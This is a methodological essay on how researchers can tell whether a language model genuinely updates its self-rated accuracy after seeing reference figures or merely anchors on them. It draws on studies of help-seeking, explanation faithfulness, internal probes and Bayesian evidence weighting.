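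A choice with consequences, such as whether to ask for help, is the hardest test to pass by repeating a number. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an expert is right 95 percent of the time, and the model loses 0.2 points for asking the expert. Asking is worthwhile when the model's chance of being right is below 0.95 − 0.2, or 75 percent. A model that lowers its estimate from 80 to 70 percent should therefore start asking on a typical question.

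Models' choices reflect their confidence to some extent. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B's confidence, measured beforehand, predicted when it would decline to answer. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions to attempt a task were roughly rational given their overly optimistic estimates of success.

But some models ask for help for reasons unrelated to the likely score. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open models answer 2,291 questions themselves or consult an expert at various score penalties. All seven asked more often when they were less confident. Yet at the highest penalty, where even a correct expert answer earned less than a wrong answer of their own, they still asked on 21 to 94 percent of questions. When there was no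 penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 percent should have increased requests by at least 42 percentage points, but requests never changed by more than about 6 points in either direction. If a model's requests for help don't depend on the penalty or the expert's accuracy, they are a poor test of whether it has revised a belief.

A model may also make more requests in response to words that express doubt. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" into the reasoning of nine open models just before they chose between answering and using a tool. Tool use was typically 20.6 percentage points higher with the doubtful sentence than with the confident one. But only 42 percent of the changed decisions suited the model's actual ability on the question, 2 points more than random changes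 would have achieved. A lower self-rating could have the same effect as the doubtful sentence.

The researcher should therefore check which questions the model requests help on, as well as how many. Suppose it would get 60 of 200 questions wrong and requests help on 60. If those requests were random, about 18 of them (30%) would fall on questions it would get wrong. If a revision raises the number of requests but still no more than 30% of them fall on such questions, the model is requesting help more often without selecting the right questions any better than chance.

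### How well the revision holds up

A revision may carry over to other tasks and still be shallow. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests of what they call belief depth. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, either in a carefully written prompt or by training it on thousands of invented documents. They tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as programming an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, and whether it still treated the fact as true under scrutiny and argument. They also examined the model's internal activity.

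Facts from the prompt passed the first test, because the model used them even in estimates several steps removed from the original claim. But it often abandoned them when the researchers told it to rely on common sense, or when another model argued against them for four turns. Under the same challenges, the model kept most facts from training, but not the most implausible ones.

A reference distribution is also information in a prompt, so a self-rating based on it may well influence related answers but not hold up under questioning. That would not necessarily be a fault. Slocum and colleagues used false facts, and a model that drops a false claim after checking it against what it knows is reasoning well. A model should be harder to argue out of a true report about comparable models, because it usually knows little that contradicts the report.

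A researcher can test a revised self-rating by having a second model argue, without new evidence, that the rating is wrong, and by challenging the first rating the same way in other conversations. Suppose a model first rated itself 80 and then revised the rating to 70. If it returns to 80 in most conversations where the 70 is challenged, but rarely gives up the 80 when that is challenged, it held the revised rating less firmly than the original, even if the 70 had already carried over to its forecasts and requests for help. If it gives up both ratings equally often, the test shows a general readiness to yield and provides little evidence about the revision itself.

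## What explanations and internal activity can add

Measuring what a model does can show whether its revised rating is accurate, but not how the model arrived at it. A researcher can simply ask the model why it changed its rating. A model that has lowered its rating from 80 to 70 might explain that similar models averaged 60, so its first estimate was probably too high. But it could write the same explanation whether it had updated its belief or merely anchored on the 60. If the model's weights are public, a researcher can also examine its internal activity for signs of how the 60 affected the rating.

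### Stated reasons and actual influences

The reasons models give for their choices only partly match the factors that predict those choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models from four families choose between two options, such as drugs with low, medium or high levels of efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. After choosing, the model said which attribute had mattered most.

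The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute from its choices on 400 problems. Across all models, these weights correctly predicted 80.4 percent of choices on 100 new problems. But the models named the attribute that should have mattered most according to these weights only 61.0 percent of the time. When the models were asked in fresh conversations to score how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice, the top-scoring attribute matched the weights 61.3 percent of the time. Making the choice therefore gave the models no visible advantage in explaining it.

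Mismatches were more common when the top two attributes were nearly tied (42 percent of cases) than when one was clearly ahead (11 percent). The estimated weights could also have been wrong, so Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and removed the attribute favoured by the weights and the one named by the model in turn. Removing the first changed the choice in 59.2 percent of cases, and removing the second changed it in 36.0 percent. The weights were therefore a better guide than the models' explanations to which attribute affected the choice, at least in these artificial two-way choices.

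Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief". The models behaved as if they had fairly stable priorities, but they could report them only partly. The same method would work for self-ratings. A researcher could estimate how much the supplied average, its spread and the source label each affect the revised rating, then check whether the model names the one with the largest effect.

### How to ask for a reason

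The wording of the question can matter more than its timing. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small self-published study, gave two Claude models 30 estimation questions with misleading figures. One prompt put the population of Senegal at 54 million, about three times the true number. The models listed anything in the prompt that "could bias" their estimate, either just before or just after giving it. They mentioned the misleading figure at least 98 percent of the time in both cases, contrary to the hypothesis that they would mention it more often beforehand.

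These mentions revealed little about whether the figure had actually influenced the estimates. It had moved the typical answer substantially in only 8 of the 60 combinations of question and model. But the models were not necessarily wrong to mention it, because a misleading figure could bias an estimate even if it didn't in that case. When a second experiment asked only for what had "actually changed" the estimate, the models mentioned the figure 8.9 percent of the time beforehand and 5.0 percent afterwards.

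The new wording also made the answers more informative. Models mentioned the figure in 10 of the 24 replies where their estimate had moved at least 15 percent toward it, but in only 15 of the other 336. They still failed to mention more than half of the apparent influences.

This evidence is limited. In seven of the eight combinations where the figure had a substantial effect, the typical answer repeated it exactly, perhaps because the model accepted it as a source. The scoring rules also became stricter when the wording changed. A sample of 60 replies to the new wording, scored under the original rules, showed no sign that models mentioned the figure more often when it had an effect. The study covered only two models from one developer, and its only reviewers were AI agents.

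Asking models to list what influenced their estimates also seemed to weaken those influences. The figure had a substantial effect in 13.3 percent of combinations when models only gave an estimate, and in 6.7 to 8.3 percent when they also listed influences. A self-rating experiment should ask for reasons in a new message after the second rating, without announcing this in advance, so that the request can't affect the ratings.

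### Testing a stated reason

A researcher can test a stated reason by removing or changing the information it refers to. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use a formal version of this test in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They insert a word or phrase into a question, then record whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the insertion. Applied to self-ratings, the test has four possible outcomes, since the rating may or may not change and the explanation may or may not mention the insertion.

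| Effect of removing the figures | Explanation cites the figures | Explanation doesn't cite them |
|---|---|---|
| The rating changes | Accurate account | Unreported influence |
| The rating stays the same | False claim of influence | Accurate account |

The correlation between influence and mention summarises many such results. It is 1 if the model cites the figures exactly when they matter, and a model that always or never cites them gets no credit. For the 360 replies to the "actually changed" wording in *The Self-Report Inversion*, the correlation is 0.37.

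Training can improve this score. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning insertions only when those insertions had changed the answer, and the correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. With a different kind of training, the models learned to predict which insertions would change their answers but still had trouble mentioning them in their explanations. A model may therefore have usable information about an influence but leave that influence out of its explanation.

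Self-ratings vary by chance, so the researcher should compare averages over many runs. Suppose a model's rating averages 79 when it is asked again and 70 after it sees an average of 60 from a measured source. The model explains that it lowered its rating because the figures were measured on the same test. If its rating averages 78 when the same figures are labeled as random, the results support this explanation. If it averages 71, the measured label accounts for only one point of the nine-point drop, so the stated reason is mostly wrong even though the figures did lower the rating.

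*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of this kind don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because even removing a comma can unexpectedly change an answer. Researchers can allow for this by also removing an irrelevant sentence of similar length and counting only the additional effect of removing the figures.

An accurate explanation can still describe a bad reason. If a model lowers its rating because a slot machine averaged 60, and its explanation gives that reason, the explanation is accurate, but what it describes is anchoring.

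### Tracing a number inside a model

Internal evidence comes from the calculations that produce a model's text. A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It updates these lists in a series of layers, where attention heads carry information between tokens and other components process the information at each token. The model then gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Researchers can record this activity in open models and change parts of it to see how the output changes.

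In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used this access to trace the effect of a decoy. They added a low or a high slot-machine number to 100 estimation questions with nine answer options each. In matching control prompts, they replaced the number with a string of Xs with the same number of tokens. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

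They measured the contest between two of the options:

m = logit of the correct answer − logit of the anchor answer

If the number lowers m by 1, the odds of the correct answer relative to the anchor answer fall by a factor of about 2.7. The average drop in m ranged from 0.12 for the base Llama model with low numbers to 7.10 for the instruction-trained Qwen model with high ones. Larger drops tended to go with larger shifts in the model's average answer, though the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.75.

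Owusu and colleagues then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the drop. To check their ranking, they ran the control prompt, kept its activity in the top-ranked connections, and replaced the activity in all the others with activity from the prompt that contained the number. If the top-ranked connections account for the drop, m should stay near its control value. Keeping the top 5 percent of connections preserved between 41 percent and all of the difference in m, depending on the model and the number. Random sets of the same size preserved almost none of it.

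Ranking connections worked better than ranking whole components. On a summary score where 1 is best, the strongest method for ranking connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while no method for ranking components scored above 0.71. The effect therefore seems to depend more on routes through the network than on a few biased components.

About two-thirds of the top connections were the same for low and high numbers, and a ranking based on low numbers worked almost as well for high ones. Rankings transferred less reliably between the base and instruction-trained versions of a model. For the base Qwen model with low numbers, the top 5 percent of connections in its own ranking preserved 92 percent of the difference, but the top 5 percent in the instruction-trained version's ranking preserved only 29 percent. A researcher would therefore need to repeat the analysis for each model.

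### Why a pathway doesn't identify a bias

The experiment compared an irrelevant number with no number, so the pathways it found might also carry informative numbers. Finding those pathways active when a model revises its self-rating would not show that the revision was irrational.

Research on copying from the prompt supports this caution. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random word. But related context can also help models answer correctly. Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" or "football". After the researchers added a sentence about the main language of Russia, its top answers included "Spanish".

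Still, harmful copying may be partly separable from useful attention to context. For questions about capital cities, Niu and colleagues switched off 36 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The distracting answer's average rank among possible next tokens fell from about 38th to about 1,290th, while performance on arithmetic, spelling and translation tasks changed little. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) found a similar tendency to repeat whole sentences in 26 models and reduced it by switching off 2 to 4 percent of the heads.

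Zheng and Shi (2026) found in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* that different kinds of factual question involve some of the same heads, and that switching off these shared heads can reduce harmful copying without disrupting simple uses of context. But those simple uses, such as correcting a spelling from an example, are very different from giving a relevant statistic the right weight.

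Copying also does not fully explain the anchoring result. The models answered with the letter of an option, so they could not simply repeat the slot machine's number.

### The missing comparison

Researchers have not yet compared the pathways through which reliable and random figures affect a model's self-ratings. An experiment could present the report of an average of 60 in two versions, one labeled as measured results and the other as random. Each version needs a control in which Xs replace the 60. Comparing each version with its own control removes most of the effect of the label's wording.

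The comparison between the correct answer and the anchor answer needs adapting for self-ratings, because the model's true accuracy may not be among the options and the justified rating may lie between the first rating and the reference mean. For example, comparing only 80 and 60 could miss a move to 70. The average rating, weighted by the probability the model gives each option, would be a better target.

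The experiment also needs an open model whose rating responds to both versions, because if the random figure doesn't change the rating, there is no effect to trace. Suppose the 60 lowers the rating by nine points when labeled reliable and by four when labeled random. The researcher finds the main pathways behind each effect and counts how many the two effects share. For comparison, the researcher should also trace one label's effect twice, using different traits each time, because even two analyses of the same effect won't agree perfectly.

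The more informative test is to block the effect of the 60 along the random-label pathways while the model reads the reliable version. If the nine-point drop remains, the model can respond to reliable figures without those pathways. If the drop disappears, the model's response to reliable figures depends on them too.

Even if the model used the same pathways for both sources, it might treat them differently, for example by weakening the signal when a number is labeled random. The four-point drop would still be the evidence of anchoring.

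### Comparing a rating with a probe

A probe is a simple readout that researchers train to detect something in a model's internal activity. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared probes with numeric self-ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To build the wellbeing probe, they had a model answer neutral questions while acting happy and again while acting sad. The difference in average activity between the two sets of answers defines a direction, and the probe score measures how far the model's activity lies along it.

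Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each took part in 100 ten-turn conversations. After every reply, the researchers asked the model questions such as how happy it was right now, from 0 to 9. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so earlier ratings could not influence later ones.

The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores for the reply just before the question. Even where there was a clear positive link, the probe explained an average of only 2.0 percent of the variation in ratings. This figure was 13.6 percent when the researchers read the probe at the start of the model's answer to the question.

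Asking the question typically moved the probe score by 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. An unrelated question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. In an accuracy experiment, the first request for a rating could similarly change the state that the second rating reflects, so researchers should read any probe both before and after the first request.

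Artificially shifting the activity along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But of the four probes, the rating was linked most strongly to its own in only 9 of the 32 combinations. For example, a happiness rating might track the interest probe more closely than the wellbeing probe.

Ratings of confidence in a specific answer may have a firmer basis. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which rated its confidence in answers to trivia questions. Information used in the rating was already present at the line break after the answer, before the model read the request for a rating. When the researchers replaced the model's internal activity at that point with activity from a low-confidence answer, the rating fell, though the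 question and answer stayed the same.

A rating of general accuracy doesn't follow a specific answer, so it may not work this way. A researcher could find out what a revised rating depends on by blocking attention from the second rating to the first rating, the reference figures or the example questions. If blocking one of these has no effect, the revised rating could still depend on it, because information can take indirect routes. Kumaran and colleagues found that blocking the direct route from the line break had an effect in a shorter prompt but not in a longer one.

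### What agreement and disagreement show

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to estimate a model's accuracy from its internal activity. If both the probe's estimate and the self-rating fall from 80 to 70 after the model is given the reference figures, the change probably involves more than how the model uses the rating scale. Anchoring could still explain the change, since a decoy might move both. The probe may also be detecting the number the model is about to write rather than an assessment of accuracy. An estimate taken before the model reads the second request is less likely to have this problem.

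If the rating falls but the probe's estimate stays at 80, the model may have changed only its answer. Or the probe may mainly detect how hard the example questions look to the model, and a report about other models gives little reason for that to change. In that case, the model could have justifiably revised its rating using information that the probe doesn't detect.

A probe can miss its target because it learns whatever distinguished its training examples. Martorell and Bianchi trained their probes on models acting out a state, and acknowledge that the probes may measure the feeling expressed in the text rather than an independent internal state. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from activity at several points where changing that activity didn't affect the rating.

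Researchers therefore need to check an accuracy probe by testing its predictions against measured accuracy in subjects left out of the probe's training. They can then shift the model's activity along the probe's direction. If the self-rating and requests for help both change, the model probably uses what the probe detects. Shifts of the same size in random directions should have much less effect.

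## What each pattern of results implies

The table lists eight patterns of ratings, forecasts and choices that a self-rating experiment might produce. For each, it gives the conclusion the pattern favours, another possible explanation, and a test that could help decide between them.

| Pattern | Favours | Remains possible | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only figures labelled reliable move the rating, and they move it further when the spread is narrow or the sample large | Updating | A learned response to words such as "reliable" | Replace the label with the source's past errors |
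| Reliable and random figures move it equally | Anchoring | Disbelief in the random label | Use a slot machine's result |
| The answer repeats the mean exactly | Copying | The mean is the best estimate available | Add new evidence and measure the next revision |
| Every value produces the same shift | A reaction to the request or to an unfavourable comparison | Anchoring too weak to detect | Add averages above the first rating |
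| The rating changes but forecasts and behaviour don't | A change in how the model uses the scale | A real change too small to affect behaviour | Use decisions close to the switching point |
| Average accuracy improves but differences between traits disappear | Reliance on the supplied mean | The original differences were mostly noise | Supply one overall average |
| Nothing moves | Nothing by itself | Confidence, stubbornness or a justified decision not to revise | Show the model its own marks |
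| Traits or models show different patterns | Separate conclusions | Chance | Test the difference on new data |

### How much a result should count

A result is strong evidence of updating only if it would be much less likely without updating. Movement toward the mean is weak evidence because anchoring can also produce it. Suppose a model that updates would move toward the mean in 80 percent of experiments, and a model that only anchors would do so in 70 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14. A researcher who first considered the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of updating from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

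Source selectivity is more informative. If it would appear in 80 percent of experiments under updating and 10 percent under anchoring, the ratio is 8, and finding it raises the probability of updating from 50 to 89 percent. Finding no selectivity would lower the probability to 18 percent. These figures are illustrative. A researcher can get better ones before the experiment by simulating both kinds of model with the noise found in the preliminary runs.

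The ratio compares only the two explanations used to calculate it. A model that has merely learned to react to the word "reliable" might also show selectivity 80 percent of the time, in which case the result would not distinguish it from a model that updates its beliefs.

A researcher can multiply the ratios from several tests only if, under each explanation, passing one test doesn't make passing another more likely. Two wordings of the selectivity test, each with a ratio of 8, would then give a combined ratio of 64. But an anchoring model that passed the first test because the word "measured" drew attention to the number will probably pass a second test that uses the same word. If the chance of passing the second test after passing the first is 90 percent under updating and 70 percent under anchoring, the second test contributes a ratio of only 1.29, and the combined ratio is about 10.

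Similar tests can give closely correlated results. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured one of the options. The effects of the friend's and the dog's hints on the same question and option correlated at 0.78 to 0.89, depending on the model. A second test of a different kind, such as whether the model asks for help more often in new conversations, usually adds more evidence than a reworded version of the first.

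### Movement only for reliable figures

This pattern is the best evidence of updating, especially if the weight on the reference falls as the spread widens. The weights don't have to match the benchmark formula exactly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise beliefs in context, so almost no model would count as updating if an exact match were required. Weights in the right order are evidence of updating, and their size shows how well the model updates.

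Sample size is a harder test. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, an estimate based on a summary of 64 coin tosses should have been eight times as resistant to new evidence as one based on a summary of 8. Resistance changed by a factor of only 0.7 to 3.5 in the three smallest models, and grew about fifteenfold in Qwen3.8-27B. A model can therefore adjust for sample size in the right direction but by far too little or too much.

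Following a shifted distribution will often make the rating less accurate, but it isn't a mistake by the standard of Shapira and colleagues, who judge a revision by the support available at the time. The shifted conditions show how the model uses figures, but checking whether revision makes ratings more accurate requires the true distribution.

### A learned response to the word "reliable"

Training may have taught the model to move its self-rating toward any number that appears near words like "reliable" or "measured", regardless of the source's quality. This is a reasonable worry because, in a large test described in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), models distinguished reliable from unreliable sources at close to chance and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. The paper also cites evidence that models prefer institutional sources, but that this preference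 reverses when a less credible source repeats its claim several times.

Guo and colleagues trained a small network on artificial questions with hints from two sources, one informative and one useless. Then they rewarded it equally for following either source. The network came to follow the useless source as well, though it still followed the informative one more. A selective system can therefore still be moved by worthless hints, though this result doesn't establish that language models learned to follow hints in the same way.

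Everything a language model does depends on training, so a learned response can still be belief updating. The objection holds only if the response depends on the word rather than on the quality of the evidence. A researcher can test which it depends on by removing the word. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) provides a template in which fictional informants with different accuracy records make the same claim.

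For self-ratings, the prompt could list the averages that "Source K" and "Source M" reported for eight earlier tests, next to the measured averages. Suppose K was typically off by 2 points and M by 25, and one of them now reports that comparable models average 60. In the opening example, the justified rating is about 70 if the report comes from K and 78 if it comes from M. The researcher should swap the names in half of the conversations, in case the letter itself affects the model's rating.

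Showing the model a source's past errors is a better test than stating the source's accuracy, because a model could also learn to follow sources with high percentages beside them. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) described the source of a wrong answer as correct 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. Gemma's rate of following the source rose from 1.3 to 8.8 to 58.6 percent, and Claude's went from 2.6 to 2.1 to 20.3 percent, while GPT-5.4's stayed fairly stable. The paper treats this as evidence that models respond to the stated number, not as proof that any model trusts sources to the right degree.

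The most direct test makes the word contradict the record, for instance by calling M "reliable" although its past reports were far off. If the rating still moves further for K, the word doesn't explain the selectivity. If it moves further for M, the objection is correct for that model and wording. The objection would also gain support if the selectivity disappeared when the researcher replaced "reliable" with an unfamiliar phrase. A similar substitution greatly weakened an effect in Bose's conformity experiment, where the conformity rate of the "cooperative" Llama 3.3 70B fell from 46.2 percent to 3.8 percent when invented symbols replaced the lines.

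### Equal movement for both labels

If reliable and random figures move the rating equally far, anchoring is the leading explanation. The model may instead have treated the random label as false, but that explanation fails if a slot machine's result moves the rating just as far.

The researcher also has to show that the movements are equal, and Jhang warns that non-significant tests don't establish equivalence. Jhang set 0.10 in advance as the smallest index difference that would matter. With the noise assumed in the invented data set, a researcher testing a single trait would need more than 400 runs per condition to get an interval for source selectivity that fits between −0.10 and 0.10.

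### Updating and anchoring together

A model can respond to the quality of the evidence and also be influenced by the number itself. Guo and colleagues found signs of both when they told two models how accurate the source of a hint was. Both models moved toward the suggested option even when told that the source was right 25 percent of the time or never. Each question had four options, so a source that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than guessing, and a source that is never right rules out the option it names.

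Both models shifted their ratings more when the source's stated accuracy was higher. As that accuracy rose from 5 to 95 percent, the shift in the option's log-odds grew by 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and by 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B. Bayes' rule required an increase of 5.89, so the models' increases were about 25 and 7 percent of the correct size, respectively.

Poor reasoning may account for some of the movement toward useless hints, because a model has to work out that a suggestion from a source with zero accuracy is evidence against the suggested option. When a professor said directly that an option was wrong, both models moved away from it. But they still moved slightly toward options suggested by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". Both models were very small and were answering multiple-choice questions, so the proportions may be quite different when larger models revise their self-ratings.

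In the invented data set, the slope was 0.47 for figures labeled reliable and 0.07 for figures labeled random. If anchoring is equally strong under both labels, it accounts for about a seventh of the movement after reliable figures, and updating accounts for the rest. That estimate could be too low or too high. A reliable label might make the model attend more to the number, which would strengthen anchoring. Or the model might treat the random figures as partly informative, in which case some of the 0.07 is updating too.

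The split is also imprecise. Even with a hundred runs per condition, the upper end of the interval for the random slope was 0.21, which would make anchoring responsible for nearly half of the movement, so a range is more accurate than a single percentage. The total slope of 0.47 is close to the justified 0.5, but this may be partly an accident, with anchoring making up for an update that was too small.

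### Exact repetition of the mean

A model that repeats a reliable statistic about itself can be giving the correct answer. All 18 models in Yin and colleagues' study did this, and it would be odd to count that as a failure. Repeating other models' average can also be correct when the first rating is typically off by 30 points, as in the earlier example.

When a model repeats a figure it was shown, this is evidence against updating if the figures were labelled random, or if the model gives the same answer however widely they are spread. In doubtful cases, the researcher can add evidence and see how the model revises its rating. *Same Answer, Different Future* used this approach because two identical estimates can rest on very different amounts of evidence.

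Suppose the model with the unreliable first rating gives a rating of about 60 and then learns that it got 17 of 20 new questions right. By Bayes' rule, it should now rate itself at about 65 if the spread was 5, and at about 79 if the spread was 20. A model that does not use the spread will change its rating by the same amount in both cases.

Failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it, because models are generally poor at it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, six models saw 64 coin tosses either one by one or as a summary. Even when both forms had produced the same estimate, sixteen further tosses moved five of the models' estimates 1.6 to 2.5 times as far after one form as after the other. Three models that reasoned first and wrote out the counts gave the original 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Letting models reason during the test would therefore help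 distinguish copying from poor arithmetic.

### The same shift for every value

If the rating falls from 80 to 71 whether the supplied average is 50, 60 or 70, the model isn't copying the average or strongly anchored to it. It may be reacting to being asked again, or to learning that similar models scored lower. Supplying an average of 90 can distinguish these. If the model is reacting to being asked again, the rating would still fall to 71, but if it is reacting to the lower scores, the rating should stay at 80 or rise.

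A more favourable explanation is that any mention of comparable models might prompt the model to account for their tendency to overrate themselves, which would be a reason to lower its rating without using the figures. The passage that mentions the comparison models but gives no scores can test this. If it also lowers the rating to 71, the figures contributed nothing, although the revision might still be an improvement.

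### A new rating with the same behaviour

When the rating changes but forecasts and choices stay the same, the model has not revised a belief in the sense used here. However, it is hard to show that behaviour stayed the same. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports that models rated a text about 0.10 points more reliable, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the prompt attributed it to the model itself. In a separate task, they corrected every wrong answer whether the prompt attributed it to themselves or to another source. But a correction rate of 100 percent leaves no room for a difference, and such a small change in ratings might not affect behaviour.

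The researcher therefore needs decisions that a real revision would change. In the earlier example, asking the expert carried a 0.2-point penalty and was worthwhile only when the model's own chance of being right was below 75 percent. With that penalty, a model that lowers its estimate from 95 to 85 percent has no reason to act differently. Reducing the penalty to 0.05 points raises the threshold to 90 percent, so the same revision should lead to more requests.

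Even then, unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the model's belief is unchanged, since a model may ask for help out of habit. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) separately measures what models state and what they do, and cautions that neither necessarily matches an underlying belief. If forecasts of specific answers, ratings on another scale and requests for help all stay the same, the best explanation for the revised rating is that the model is using the 0-to-100 scale differently.

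### Better averages with lost differences

If a model's revised ratings lose the differences between traits, this matters only if its first ratings contained real self-knowledge. If those differences were mostly noise, a model that updates well should discard them. The researcher should therefore first check whether the differences in the first ratings matched the measured differences.

Giving the model one overall average, instead of one per subject, can show how it treats these differences. In the earlier invented example, the model rated itself at 95 in history and 55 in algebra. If it is told that comparable models average 60 overall, it could lower every rating by a similar amount and keep the differences. It could instead move each rating halfway to 60, which would lower history to 77.5 and raise algebra to 57.5. Raising the algebra rating in response to a disappointing average makes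 sense only if the model had little idea which subjects it was good at.

### No movement

A rating may stay at 80 because the model already expected an average of 60, or because it fails to revise when it should or is repeating a stock answer. A positive control is a condition that should move any model that uses the information in its prompt, so it shows whether the experiment could have detected a revision. Jhang used one in an experiment on everyday decisions, in which models estimated how likely one of two options was to be better for someone. Calling an option the status quo often had little effect when the prompt explained that the label was random. Advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances changed the probabilities by more than 5 percentage points in all six model configurations. Because the advice moved the estimates, the small reactions to random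 labels are informative, although Jhang doesn't treat them as proof of no effect.

For self-ratings, the control could be to show the model its marks on 200 questions, as suggested earlier to test for stubbornness. Suppose the model first rates itself at 80, its first ratings are typically off by 10 points, and it got 55 percent of the questions right. Its rating should then fall to about 58. If the rating does fall that far, the model can revise, and the researcher should ask how informative the model considers other models' scores.

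### Different patterns across traits or models

Averages across traits can mislead in the same way as averages across runs. A model that copies the mean for half of its traits and ignores it for the rest gives it an average weight of 0.5. Kocielnik and colleagues found similar differences between traits in the correlation between self-reports and behaviour, which was 0.25 overall but 0.67 for honesty and −0.59 for implicit bias. Across individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

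Bose planned a single score for how closely models reproduce human biases, but gpt-oss-120B conformed and anchored under different conditions, and money already spent almost never affected its decisions. Bose therefore dropped the single score and reports each effect separately. A self-rating study can likewise report the two slopes, the effect of the spread and the behavioural results separately for each trait.

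Some differences between traits will be due to chance. Suppose source selectivity is 0.40 for caution, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.61, and 0.15 for accuracy, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.36. Only the first interval excludes zero, but the difference between the two estimates is 0.25, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.55. That interval includes zero, so the data don't show that the traits differ. If a researcher notices a difference only after looking at many traits, they need to test it in a new set of runs before drawing a conclusion from it.

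### Three sample conclusions

The figures in these conclusions are invented. The first suits strong evidence of updating:

Across 40 traits, the model's revised self-ratings followed averages from measured results (slope 0.46, 95 percent interval 0.40 to 0.52) but hardly followed the same averages when they were labelled random (slope 0.03, interval −0.03 to 0.09). The weight on the reference fell from 0.74 to 0.22 as the spread rose from 5 to 20 points. The model remained selective when the prompt showed each source's past errors without calling any source reliable. In new conversations that contained only the report, the model also lowered its forecasts and asked for help more often. These results support belief revision rather than number copying for the traits and wordings tested, but they do not show that the model knows more about itself than an outside observer could infer.

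Mixed results call for a statement about both influences:

Numbers labeled as measured averages moved the model's self-ratings more than numbers labeled as random did (slopes 0.45 and 0.20). If anchoring was equally strong under both labels, it accounts for about 44 percent of the movement after measured averages. A wider spread reduced the weight the model gave the reference when rating its accuracy, but not when rating its caution. Ratings fell by 10 points on average, while forecasts of specific answers fell by 3. The model used some information about the quality of the evidence, but irrelevant numbers also affected its ratings, and much of the change did not carry over to its forecasts.

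A null result can support a conclusion if the experiment was large enough and the positive control worked:

The experiment provided no evidence that the model distinguished measured averages from random ones (source selectivity 0.02, 95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.09). The interval excludes 0.10, the smallest important difference under the analysis plan, so any selectivity across these 20 traits is probably small. The model did lower its ratings after seeing its own marks on 200 questions, which shows that it could revise them. The results do not rule out updating on other kinds of evidence.
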